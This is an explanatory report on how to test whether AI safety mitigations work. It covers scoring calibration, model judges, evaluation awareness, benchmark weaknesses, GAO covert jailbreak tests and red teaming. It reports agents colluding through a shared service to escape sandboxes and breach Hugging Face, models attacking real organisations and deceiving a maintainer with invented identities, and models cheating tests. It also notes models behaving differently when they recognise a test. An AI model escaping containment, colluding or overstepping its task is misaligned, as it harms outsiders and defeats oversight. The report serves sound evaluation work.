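A scoring rule should lead different people to the same verdict on the same answer. In the ARIA pilot, the verdicts depended heavily on how annotators reached them. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues, and four of them made the 964 annotations that concerned risk.

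One question was whether the application had violated a guardrail. NIST defined a violation as releasing prohibited content or withholding permitted content. The annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times. In 111 cases they couldn't tell, and in 223 they had answered "no" or "unable to determine" to the previous question. NIST also gives a set of calibrated judgments, with 49 yes and 218 no. Calibration generally means getting annotators to apply a question consistently, for example by comparing their answers on shared cases.

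Among the definite answers, the share of violations was 29% before calibration and 18% after. The 267 calibrated judgments can't cover all 508 dialogues, so part of the gap may come from which dialogues they covered. Still, a company that used uncalibrated judgments for its baseline and calibrated ones for its filtered system could report a fall of more than a third even if the filter had no effect. The share before calibration also depends on how we count the 111 undecided answers. It is 25% if we count them all as harmless and 40% if we count them all as violations.

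The definition of a violation also makes mitigations harder to test, because a filter that replaced leaks with as many needless refusals would leave the number of violations unchanged.

NIST went on to combine annotators' labels and users' answers into scores out of 10, where a higher score means more risk. It gave three examples:

| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field test | Overall |
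|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns that comparing these scores is not meaningful, because each belongs to a different application doing a different task, so they don't show that the meal planner is the riskiest. The gap between 2.88 and 6.30 might come from the applications or from the difference between planning a trip and planning a barbecue. An evaluator would have to run both applications on the same task to separate these two causes.

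Another reason for caution is that the overall score in all three examples equals the highest of the three levels, so the meal planner's 6.30 depends entirely on the fixed prompts about hamburgers. The TV application scored worst in the field test, mainly because the users' questionnaire answers scored 5.00. The annotators' labels scored 3.58 for the field test, slightly below their 3.75 for red teaming. NIST does not offer ARIA as a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

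Human marking is slow, so developers increasingly use a language model as the judge. According to Kumari, Anthropic warned in its November paper that such judges may overlook harmful information, favour longer answers or prefer models from their own developer. They may also mark a harmful answer as safe because it includes a warning. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) tested a model judge on conversations about teenagers' mental health in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. The judge agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled answers.

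Even a judge that makes the same kinds of error with and without the filter will distort the comparison. Suppose the filter halves the true failure rate from 4% to 2%, and the judge catches 80% of failures but wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers. The measured failure rate will then fall from 6.1% (4% × 80% + 96% × 3%) to 4.5%, a drop of about a quarter instead of a half.

Errors that depend on the mitigation are worse. If the company also adds "check the label for allergens" to every recipe, a judge that rewards warnings may pass satay recipes that it would have failed before. The reported failure rate will then drop even though the recipes are otherwise the same.

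The International Network advises evaluators to check a judge against human verdicts on a representative sample. At a failure rate of 4%, a random sample of 100 answers would contain about four failures, too few to show how often the judge misses one. The company should also ask a dietitian to mark extra answers to requests that often lead to failures. These should come from runs both with and without the filter, and the dietitian shouldn't know which are which.

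### Long conversations and recognisable tests

Anthropic also criticised tests that send one prompt and mark one reply. In its example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation reveals the scam. The meal planner may have a simpler fault of this kind, such as dropping the allergy list after the third request. A test that starts a new session for every request will miss it.

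Anthropic solves this by having an AI model play the user and reply to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate, so it is more likely to fail in a longer conversation. A model with an independent 2% chance of failing at each reply would fail 2% of one-reply tests and about 18% of ten-reply tests. Testers should therefore set the same length limit for runs with and without a mitigation. The conversations will still diverge, because a blocked recipe changes what the simulated user writes next. As a result, testers can't compare the two runs line by line and will probably need more conversations to see a difference.

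A different threat is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The model may then behave differently than it would with real users. Details that rarely occur in real use can reveal a test. Eight requests in a row about Fourth of July hamburgers might do so.

The International Network advises evaluators to search transcripts for remarks in which a model mentions the test, and to report them with the results. A count of these remarks is best read as a minimum estimate of how often the model recognised the test, because it may do so without saying so. The Network describes measuring this unspoken recognition as an open area of research.

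Evaluation awareness can make a useless mitigation look effective. Suppose a model fails on 10% of the requests it treats as real and on none that it recognises as tests. At first it recognises 20% of the test requests, so the measured failure rate is 8%. The developer then retrains it on requests that resemble the test. It now recognises 60% of the test requests, and the measured rate falls to 4%, but real users still get a bad answer 10% of the time. To reduce this risk, testers can copy the form of real sessions, including spelling mistakes, and avoid test cases that resemble the ones used in retraining.

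### Recording the run

Somebody else should be able to repeat the test and check the verdicts. The International Network advises evaluators to keep the full inputs and outputs and the judge's logs, as well as the summary scores. They should also record the versions of the model and the code, the company that served the model, the prompts and settings, and whether safeguards were on. Yu and colleagues add the date of access and the random seeds, the starting numbers for any random choices in the test.

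A model's outputs may vary between runs with identical settings, even when its *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters into its choice of words, is set to zero. One possible cause is how the provider groups requests for processing. Different providers can also serve the same model with noticeably different capabilities. The company should use one provider and alternate between runs with and without the filter, so that an unannounced change to the model affects both.

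Both versions also need the same limit on computing power, because otherwise one might do better only by using more. For systems that carry out tasks over many steps, DCOD gives the example of a limit of 500,000 weighted *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

Full logs also help evaluators catch cheating. Models have raised their scores by searching for answers online or finding solution files left in the test environment. Internet access is one reason to isolate a test, and Smith reports that NIST's draft treats the choice of whether to allow it as especially consequential.

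### How existing benchmarks measure up

A company could borrow a published safety benchmark instead of designing its own test, but these benchmarks have many of the weaknesses described above. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 (81%) test only predefined risks, for instance with fixed prompts that researchers expect to produce toxic text. Another 33 search for new forms of risks that researchers already understand, and only two look for entirely unforeseen risks. Most use single exchanges (68%) and fixed data (89%). Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative.

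The 81% figure is more worrying for someone looking for unknown failures than for someone checking a fix. A company that already knows about the peanuts wants to test for a predefined risk. Such a test becomes a problem if the company treats a good result as evidence of general safety, or if the fix creates a fault that nobody defined in advance.

Scoring is weak even for known risks. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main result is a pass or failure rate, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harm. Yu and colleagues also object to presenting a benchmark's failure rate as the probability of failure in use. They propose multiplying the share of requests a model does not refuse by how common such requests are among real users.

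They apply this formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. In one benchmark, it refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. These requests made up 0.05% and 5.93% of queries, respectively, in a collection of real conversations. By the formula, roughly 1 in 90,000 queries is an unrefused request about self-harm, and 1 in 110 is an unrefused request for sexual content. The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula. An answered request is not necessarily harmful, so these figures are only estimates of exposure.

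McGregor and colleagues studied how benchmarks can mislead their users. They used 26 benchmarks to list 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 countermeasures, which they turned into a scoring system called BenchRisk. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1. A countermeasure lowers one or both, and the benchmark earns points equal to the fall in the product of severity and likelihood.

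For example, a benchmark can become less reliable if developers run it as often as they like. McGregor and colleagues give this risk a severity of 0.8. They estimate that restricting on-demand evaluation cuts its likelihood by 70%, from 1 to 0.3. Severity multiplied by likelihood then falls from 0.8 to 0.24, so a benchmark with that restriction gets 0.56 points. They add up the points for each of five qualities (comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity) and convert each total to a scale of 0 to 100.

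Most benchmarks scored lowest on longevity. Twenty-four of the 26 scored 28 or less, largely because academic researchers publish their data so that others can repeat the work. The two exceptions, AILuminate and the private version of ARC-AGI, keep important material secret. AILuminate had the highest average, 74, but at least one BenchRisk author also worked on it.

The points rest on expert estimates, and experts disagree. When five of the authors separately scored one benchmark, they agreed on 117 of the 196 countermeasures. McGregor and colleagues also plan to let benchmark makers report their own practices without evidence, reasoning that the makers know details outsiders don't. The meal-planning company would benefit more from checking its own test against the list of 57 failures than from comparing benchmarks by their scores.

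## Keeping the test from reaching the outside world

The meal planner in the earlier examples only writes text. It can produce a thousand dangerous recipes during a test without hurting anyone, because nobody cooks them. Suppose the company now lets it order ingredients from a supermarket. A test on the live ordering system could buy a thousand baskets of groceries, and if an order failed, the planner might message the shop's staff or try another customer's account. So the company has to decide what the planner can reach during the test, as well as which requests to send it.

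Keeping tests from reaching the outside world became a serious problem in 2026 for people who test *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. To measure hacking ability, testers ask agents to break into computers, often with the safeguards off. They run these tests in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment (unrelated to the EU's regulatory sandboxes). In July, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each discovered that agents in such tests had acted against real people or organisations. Each of the three testers had relied on a different false assumption about its test environment.

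### OpenAI: a sandbox with a shared service

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately. But they shared an internal service for installing software packages, and that service could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used the service to leave messages for one another, then exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

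OpenAI invited researchers from Redwood Research and from METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, so they looked for information about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

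OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but it wrongly assumed that agents without a direct connection could not get online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report shows that an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.

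OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through other services, although some may use a service that supplies stored web content. It is adding separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster of machines, so that an agent that defeats one still faces the other. When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in training or evaluation, monitors must read its written reasoning. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The evidence for these fixes comes only from OpenAI, because checking them was outside the independent investigation's scope.

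### Anthropic: a simulation that was online

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models had gained access to the systems of a total of three real organisations.

The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, so the models did not have to break out of anything. In one scenario, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It concluded that the target was real but carried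 on. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic notes that its newest model behaved best, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and encountered different evidence that their targets were real.

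The company stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has promised more continuous monitoring and more rigorous checks on suppliers. It thinks the models might never have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. The two victims it had managed to reach by the time of its announcement had not noticed the intrusions, so testers can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a test stayed inside its sandbox.

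### UK AISI: a judgement made for weaker models

UK AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one hacking challenge across seven models, with the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, thanks to an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

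Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These counts are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere. Some of the prompts misled agents into believing they could not solve the task within its rules. Some agents also picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not independent.

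AISI had judged the risk of an open connection acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had also assumed that models with alignment training did not need an instruction to leave outsiders alone. General security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff shut down every run within an hour.

AISI is now adding finer network controls to its simulated networks, along with monitoring that can block an action during a run and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Its evaluators must justify internet access instead of getting it by default. On 1 October, AISI published an update on these changes and the work that remained.

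### Sealed or connected

A properly sealed simulation would not have affected any of these outsiders. It also keeps an agent from looking up the answers, and it makes a fair baseline easier to run, because testers can reset a simulation, whereas live websites change from day to day.

Sealing off a test makes it less realistic. A simulated company may have six web pages and no customers, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Sealing can also block access to something the task needs. In May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task with links to Google Drive files that the agent couldn't open from inside the sandbox. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried and failed to get online through the package service.

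A connected test avoids these problems, but the model may still not treat its surroundings as real. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' clocks showed the year as 2026. Anthropic's test therefore exposed outsiders to harm without showing how the model acts when it accepts that its targets are real. AISI can't yet say when its own agent understood that its actions had real effects.

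The case for sealing is very strong when a test involves hacking with the safeguards off. I think a live connection would be justified in such a test only if the owners of every system the agent can reach have agreed to it. A small connected test makes more sense for the meal planner. An employee could approve each grocery order, and the company might learn that the supermarket replaces an out-of-stock sauce with one that contains peanuts, which a dummy shop would probably never do.

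Testers can often get some of the realism of outside access by copying parts of the outside world into the sandbox, such as stored web pages or a shop that accepts orders and delivers nothing. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Testers can observe this behaviour in a simulation without putting real maintainers at risk, although the rate may differ from the rate outside.

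Tests of mitigations need extra care because one side of the comparison runs the model without the mitigation. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's public products made these attacks more than 100 times less frequent in some cases. The sandbox therefore has to contain the unprotected version, even if customers will only ever use the protected one. Both versions should run in the same sandbox so that only the mitigation differs.

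### What the American agencies recommend

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers and testers of highly capable agents, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They cover cases in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits, without an instruction from the operator or an attacker. Drawing on the fuller accounts in The Vanguard USA and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a tester could use the practices as a checklist:

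- **Least access.** Give the agent only the information, systems and tools that its task requires.
- **Allowlisted networks.** Block every destination that is not on a strict list, and send permitted traffic through a monitored gateway.
- **Single-use machines.** Where possible, discard the infrastructure after each run.
- **Containment tested beforehand.** Have people and AI systems attack the controls and the monitors before relying on them. Use AI attackers only where an escape could not harm critical systems.
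- **A shutdown plan.** Decide in advance how to stop the agent if it oversteps, if a control fails, or if a monitor goes down or shows signs of tampering. Keep the evidence, and check every layer of containment before restarting.
- **Reporting.** Tell the affected parties and the government, including about near misses, and tell the public as early as feasible where that is appropriate.

OpenAI's sandbox already had something like the second and third items. Each run had its own isolated container, and package downloads went through an internal service instead of straight to public sites. But the service outlasted the runs, and agents in different containers could write to it. Single-use machines give little protection if an agent can store information somewhere that outlasts them. A gateway also needs to be hardened as much as the sandbox behind it.

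In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the agencies wrote the practices for the organisations that run agents rather than for the victims. The co-founder counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The objection is partly fair. The agencies do ask developers to coordinate with affected parties, but the practices are voluntary, so a victim that has noticed nothing still depends on the developer to tell it.

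### Testing the seal

Containment is itself a mitigation, so the claim that an environment is sealed needs evidence, just like the claim that the allergen filter works. Anthropic stated in the prompt that there was no internet access, but this was only what the company believed. Trying to open an outside website from each test machine before the run would have taken a minute and probably exposed the fault.

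At OpenAI, blocking known weaknesses and testing the repair did not keep agents offline. After agents overloaded the package service in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses it had found. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents got online again by another route, which the repair had not covered.

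A better test is to put a skilled attacker inside the sandbox, with the agent's tools and plenty of time, to probe every service the agent can reach. The attacker should be about as capable as the model, and the model itself may be the best candidate, so this trial needs an even stricter sandbox. Testers should also deliberately make a harmless but forbidden connection to see whether the monitor raises the alarm and whether they can stop the run.

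If escapes are rare, a trial without one is weak evidence that the test is contained. Anthropic found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, 1,000 randomly chosen runs would contain no incident about 96% of the time. But four of the six incidents came from a single scenario, so testers should concentrate on scenarios that make agents more likely to leave. Tasks that look impossible are good candidates. ExploitGym had 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up only 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

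OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is based on rerunning a known failure. For its review of the incident, the company had used hindsight to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, and if the current monitors include those improvements, they should be expected to catch it.

OpenAI acknowledges that establishing a sandbox's security once is not enough, because people keep changing the environment and can open gaps by accident. It is developing tools that use its own models to test the boundaries regularly. Testers also need to repeat the trial when a more capable model arrives, even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

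## Finding failures, and what a finding establishes

Once the meal-planning company has a contained test bed and a scoring rule, it can start looking for failures. It already knows about the satay, but one complaint reveals little about what else the planner gets wrong. Testers can run fixed sets of requests, ask experts to attack the system, have other models search for weaknesses, and study what happens in real use.

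### Four ways to look

A *fixed test set* is a list of requests that testers write in advance and run on every version of the system. The company might write 2,000 requests that cover the common allergens, many cuisines and the usual misspellings. This method takes the least effort to find failures that testers have already thought of, and because the list stays the same, the company can compare failure counts from month to month. But if nobody wrote a request in which the user mentions an allergy halfway through a conversation, the company could run the list for years without discovering that the system mishandles that case.

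Expert red teamers can follow up on an odd answer. A dietitian who sees the planner swap peanut butter for almond butter may ask for the same recipe again as a user who also avoids almonds. What experts find depends on their skills, time and what they think is worth trying. They also tend to list failures rather than measure how often they occur. About 40 people found 139 ways around safeguards in a two-day exercise under NIST's ARIA programme, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of failed attempts.

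In an automated search, one model writes an attack, the system answers, and a second model scores the answer. The attacking model uses the score to write its next attempt, and the loop can run thousands of times overnight. Starting from the satay request, the search might vary the dish, spelling and language until it finds that the planner ignores allergies written in Portuguese. The search is good at finding variants of a known failure but worse at finding new kinds of failure, because it tends to stay close to whatever scored well. It also misses any failure that the scoring model doesn't detect. For example, it will miss the satay failure every time if the scoring model doesn't identify peanuts as an ingredient of satay sauce.

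Real use reveals problems that testers didn't think of. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that malicious users typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages of an operation. Someone who tested each model separately might see nothing alarming. In September, Anthropic (2026) described misuse ranging from a network of fake dating apps to systems for monitoring dissidents. But a company usually notices misuse only after somebody has tried to do harm, and it can't calculate how common misuse is because it doesn't know how many cases it missed.

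### Recording a finding

Testers should first check that the system, not the test bed, caused a failure. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic admitted that its setup might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models on tasks with external tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

Testers should then repeat the request and record how often it fails, since one safe rerun after a fix is stronger evidence that the fix worked if the planner had failed in all 20 repeats than if it had failed in only 4 of them. The record should also include the attempts that didn't produce a failure, the hours spent, and a general description of the fault, such as "misses peanuts inside bought sauces". Another tester can use that description to write new requests that should fail for the same reason.

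Testers should set aside some of the failing requests before the engineers see them, and use these *held-out failures* only to test the fix. The engineers can work from the rest, and the company can rerun those on every new version to check that old faults haven't come back, which software developers call regression testing. OpenAI did this on GPT-6 Astra with *jailbreaks* (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing, and also ran new automated attacks. The new attacks matter because a developer who has seen the old jailbreaks can block those without blocking many others.

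In an older audit of security testing at US government agencies, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that some agencies documented their methods and results poorly. These agencies also left known weaknesses out of later test plans, so they never checked whether anyone had dealt with them.

### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 GAO, which investigates for Congress, tested the four most-used AI platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) without telling the companies. It released its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), to the public on 18 November. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each.

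On every platform, the investigators ran into safeguards such as refusals, removed information or a suspended account. They got past the safeguards every time and had usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. GAO did not publish the prompts or the methods, and it concealed which platform produced which result.

The investigators checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and GAO judged the plans largely viable. The plans contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event (IBTimes UK, *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, 2026). According to MeriTalk (2026), the investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details came from.

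Even so, the tests establish that determined investigators could get past the safeguards of all four products, in the versions available that spring, and obtain information that would help an attacker. GAO has long used covert tests to show that safeguards can fail. In an operation described in GAO's *Investigative Operations*, investigators used counterfeit documents to carry radioactive material across the northern and southern US borders. This proved that the border checks could fail, but it gave no way to estimate how many smugglers they stop.

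FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports a different objection from Anthropic, that GAO had no baseline of people planning the same attacks without a model and so couldn't measure *uplift*, the extra help a user gets from the tool. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. Yet GAO claims such an advantage in the online summary of its *Artificial Intelligence*. It states that the information wasn't new but that the platforms put it together in hours "rather than weeks or months", which is an estimate without the controlled comparison.

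### Why the GAO tests give no failure rate

Anthropic also argued that the tests involved too few trials for statistical significance and captured only one point in time, and GAO agreed. GAO ran one test on each platform, so it could have succeeded even on a platform where such attempts work only one time in five.

Four successes out of four suggest that attempts of this kind generally have some chance of working. But to estimate a success rate from them, we would have to treat four different products and two different scenarios as repeats of the same trial. Even then, the true rate could be well below 100%, since a 50% rate would produce four successes in a row 1 time in 16.

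It is also unclear what to count. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to GAO, and FedScoop mentions three (0.9%) that the company said fell short of its policies. The same conversations can also be counted as one test of the platform, which ChatGPT failed. An attacker who gets a useful answer on the 300th request may not care that the failure rate per response is low. Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT helps would-be attackers, because GAO's investigators chose each request to reach a particular goal.

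GAO and Anthropic also agreed that the tests don't support comparing the platforms. Random assignment keeps investigators from giving an easy scenario to a platform they favour, but with only four platforms it can't even out the differences between platforms and scenarios. Suppose the safeguards had held on both platforms in the bombing scenario and failed on both in the grid scenario. That wouldn't show that companies guard better against bombs, because two of the platforms might have weaker safeguards overall. There are six ways to divide four platforms into two pairs for the two scenarios, so chance alone would put both weaker platforms in the grid scenario one time in six. Researchers usually want that probability below one in twenty before they call a result significant.

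Comparing two platforms within a scenario is no easier. If one had failed after two hours and the other after ten, the gap might be due to a difference between the products or to an investigator's lucky guess, and GAO would have needed many more attempts on each platform to tell which.

### Why they cannot show that a later fix worked

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. That may well be true, but the GAO report can't confirm it because GAO tested only the earlier versions. Repeating the same four tests wouldn't confirm it either, because an attempt can fail by chance, just as the satay request can happen to get a safe response when it is rerun.

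OpenAI replayed the requests behind the 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The newer model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, and it refused the prompts that had led to the three bad responses. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI ran this check itself and that the report contains no independent verification.

A bigger problem is that a replay can't adapt to the new model's responses. GAO's investigators met refusals on every platform in the spring and found ways past them, so more refusals of the same requests don't show that refusals would stop them now. To find out, someone would have to attack the new model afresh and adjust to what it does. The replay also compares two whole systems, so even if Astra is harder to misuse, OpenAI can't tell from these responses whether better training or a better filter made the difference.

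The other companies may not be able to do even this much. Anthropic wrote to GAO that it took the finding seriously but couldn't verify it, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes the company's request for any further detail that would help it "reproduce the results". GAO had good reason to keep its methods out of a public report, but the companies need those details, and GAO could share them in confidence. After its older covert operations, GAO's investigators shared the results with officials of the body they had tested in a "corrective action briefing".

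### A failure rate with one safeguard switched off

In September 2026, UK AISI published results from a simulated security test that it had run many times on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model. AISI counted how often Astra completed a *supply-chain attack* (tampering with software that other people will install) against targets outside the scope of the task. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

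These are rates because AISI repeated the same situation and counted the runs both with and without an attack. A reader also needs the number of runs, since 29.2% could mean 7 of 24 or 146 of 500, and the first would be a far less certain estimate. The test drew on what testers already knew. Astra used fake identities to deceive simulated developers, as an agent in AISI's July incident had tried to do with a real developer. AISI concluded that information from earlier incidents is valuable for assessing how models behave.

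The rates still depend on the setup. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The rate might have been lower if a person had answered "no". AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

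AISI had also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI designed to block this sort of activity. OpenAI says AISI did this in its July tests to measure "underlying capability". The 29.2% is therefore the failure rate without one of the mitigations that customers normally get.

We can't tell from the published 29.2% how much the classifiers help, because the rate with them on might have been 0.3% or 27%. Comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3% doesn't isolate the classifiers' effect either, because that comparison measures a difference between models.

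AISI came closer to testing a mitigation when it clarified the instructions to specify that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. If AISI changed nothing else, the difference between the rates of completed attacks before and after the change would estimate how much the clearer instructions help.

In December AISI reported an even higher rate, again with safeguards disabled. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of their target in a simulated company network in every completed run. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and a faulty router setting gave the models an easier way in than AISI had intended. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned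 against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. AISI did not test how the attack goes with the models' safeguards on or with human defenders at work, and a company would need to know both.

### Testing knowledge and refusals together

Whether a model gives a user dangerous help depends on whether it agrees to answer and whether the answer is right. DualChem, Scale's chemistry benchmark, covers both. Experts chose its dual-use questions, and people with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. FedScoop reports that models generally got around 50% of the questions right, and the best got about 67%.

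Scale also found that the models and the experts often rated the seriousness of a question differently. Its researchers had expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern.

Measuring only refusals or only accuracy can mislead. In an invented example, model A answers 90% of a set of high-risk questions and gets half of those right, while model B answers 60% and gets 67% of those right. A therefore gives correct answers to 45% of all the questions and B to 40%, which is nearly the same. Someone who counted only refusals would think B much safer, because it refuses four times as often. Someone who measured only the accuracy of the answers would think A safer, because its answers are wrong more often.

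The combination also helps when a model changes. If a new version gives fewer correct answers to high-risk questions, testers can check whether it now refuses them or has become worse at chemistry. A developer who sees only the total might credit a safeguard for a drop caused by weaker chemistry knowledge, and correct answers would rise again once a later model knew more.

DualChem doesn't show the effect of any particular safeguard, because Scale compared different models rather than the same model with and without the safeguard. A correct answer also doesn't prove uplift, because a novice might have found it in a textbook or might not be able to use it. Scale says it wanted to study how much uplift a novice can get, but that requires a comparison with novices who have no model, which is the same comparison Anthropic wanted from GAO.

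### The dispute over red teaming

Critics of red teaming, including CSET, complain that people treat it as assurance. Good evidence supports them. By December 2025, AISI's red teamers had found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from Britain's technology department. If skilled attackers always get in, knowing that a company hired some doesn't help distinguish a safe product from an unsafe one.

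A red team's report of no failures is also weak evidence that failures are rare. By the rule of three, a rough statistical rule, 300 attempts without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%. The rule also assumes that the attempts are a random sample of the requests we care about, which a red team's attempts are not.

Defenders reply that the critics mistake the purpose of red teaming, which is to find failures that nobody knew about, and that few other methods do this before release. Yu and colleagues found that published benchmarks rarely look for unforeseen risks. AISI made a similar point after its Astra simulation, which it could build only because earlier models had already misbehaved in the way it simulated. It said that spotting failures no earlier model has shown "remains an urgent and open technical question".

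The defenders are right about the purpose of red teaming, but the critics have a valid complaint about how companies describe it. A company can avoid most of the confusion by reporting what the red team found, how long it searched and what access it had. A serious finding is a sound reason to delay a release, while failing to find one is a much weaker reason to go ahead.

A red team's results are harder to interpret when they include how much effort an attack took. DSIT says that the time AISI's experts needed to find a *universal jailbreak*, one that gets around a model's safety rules in general, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. This is more informative than a list of failures, because a safeguard that takes hours to defeat will deter some attackers. But the two generations differed in more than their safeguards, and how long one team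 takes to find its first jailbreak depends partly on luck. The measured time also applies only to the person who finds the jailbreak. Once somebody posts it online, the next attacker can copy it in minutes, until the developer blocks it.

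## Testing whether a mitigation works

After the engineers build the allergen filter based on the red team's findings, the company still has to find out whether the planner fails less often.

Developers of safeguards against misuse can follow the five steps in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. UK AISI drew them up before it took its present name in February 2025, after testing the safeguards of several large models:

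1. State the requirements. The developer turns a rule for users, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a demand that the safeguards prevent such use. It also names the people it expects to try and any assumptions it makes.
2. Write a plan that lists the safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep dangerous users out altogether, and some, such as a routine for dealing with new jailbreaks, keep the defences effective over time.
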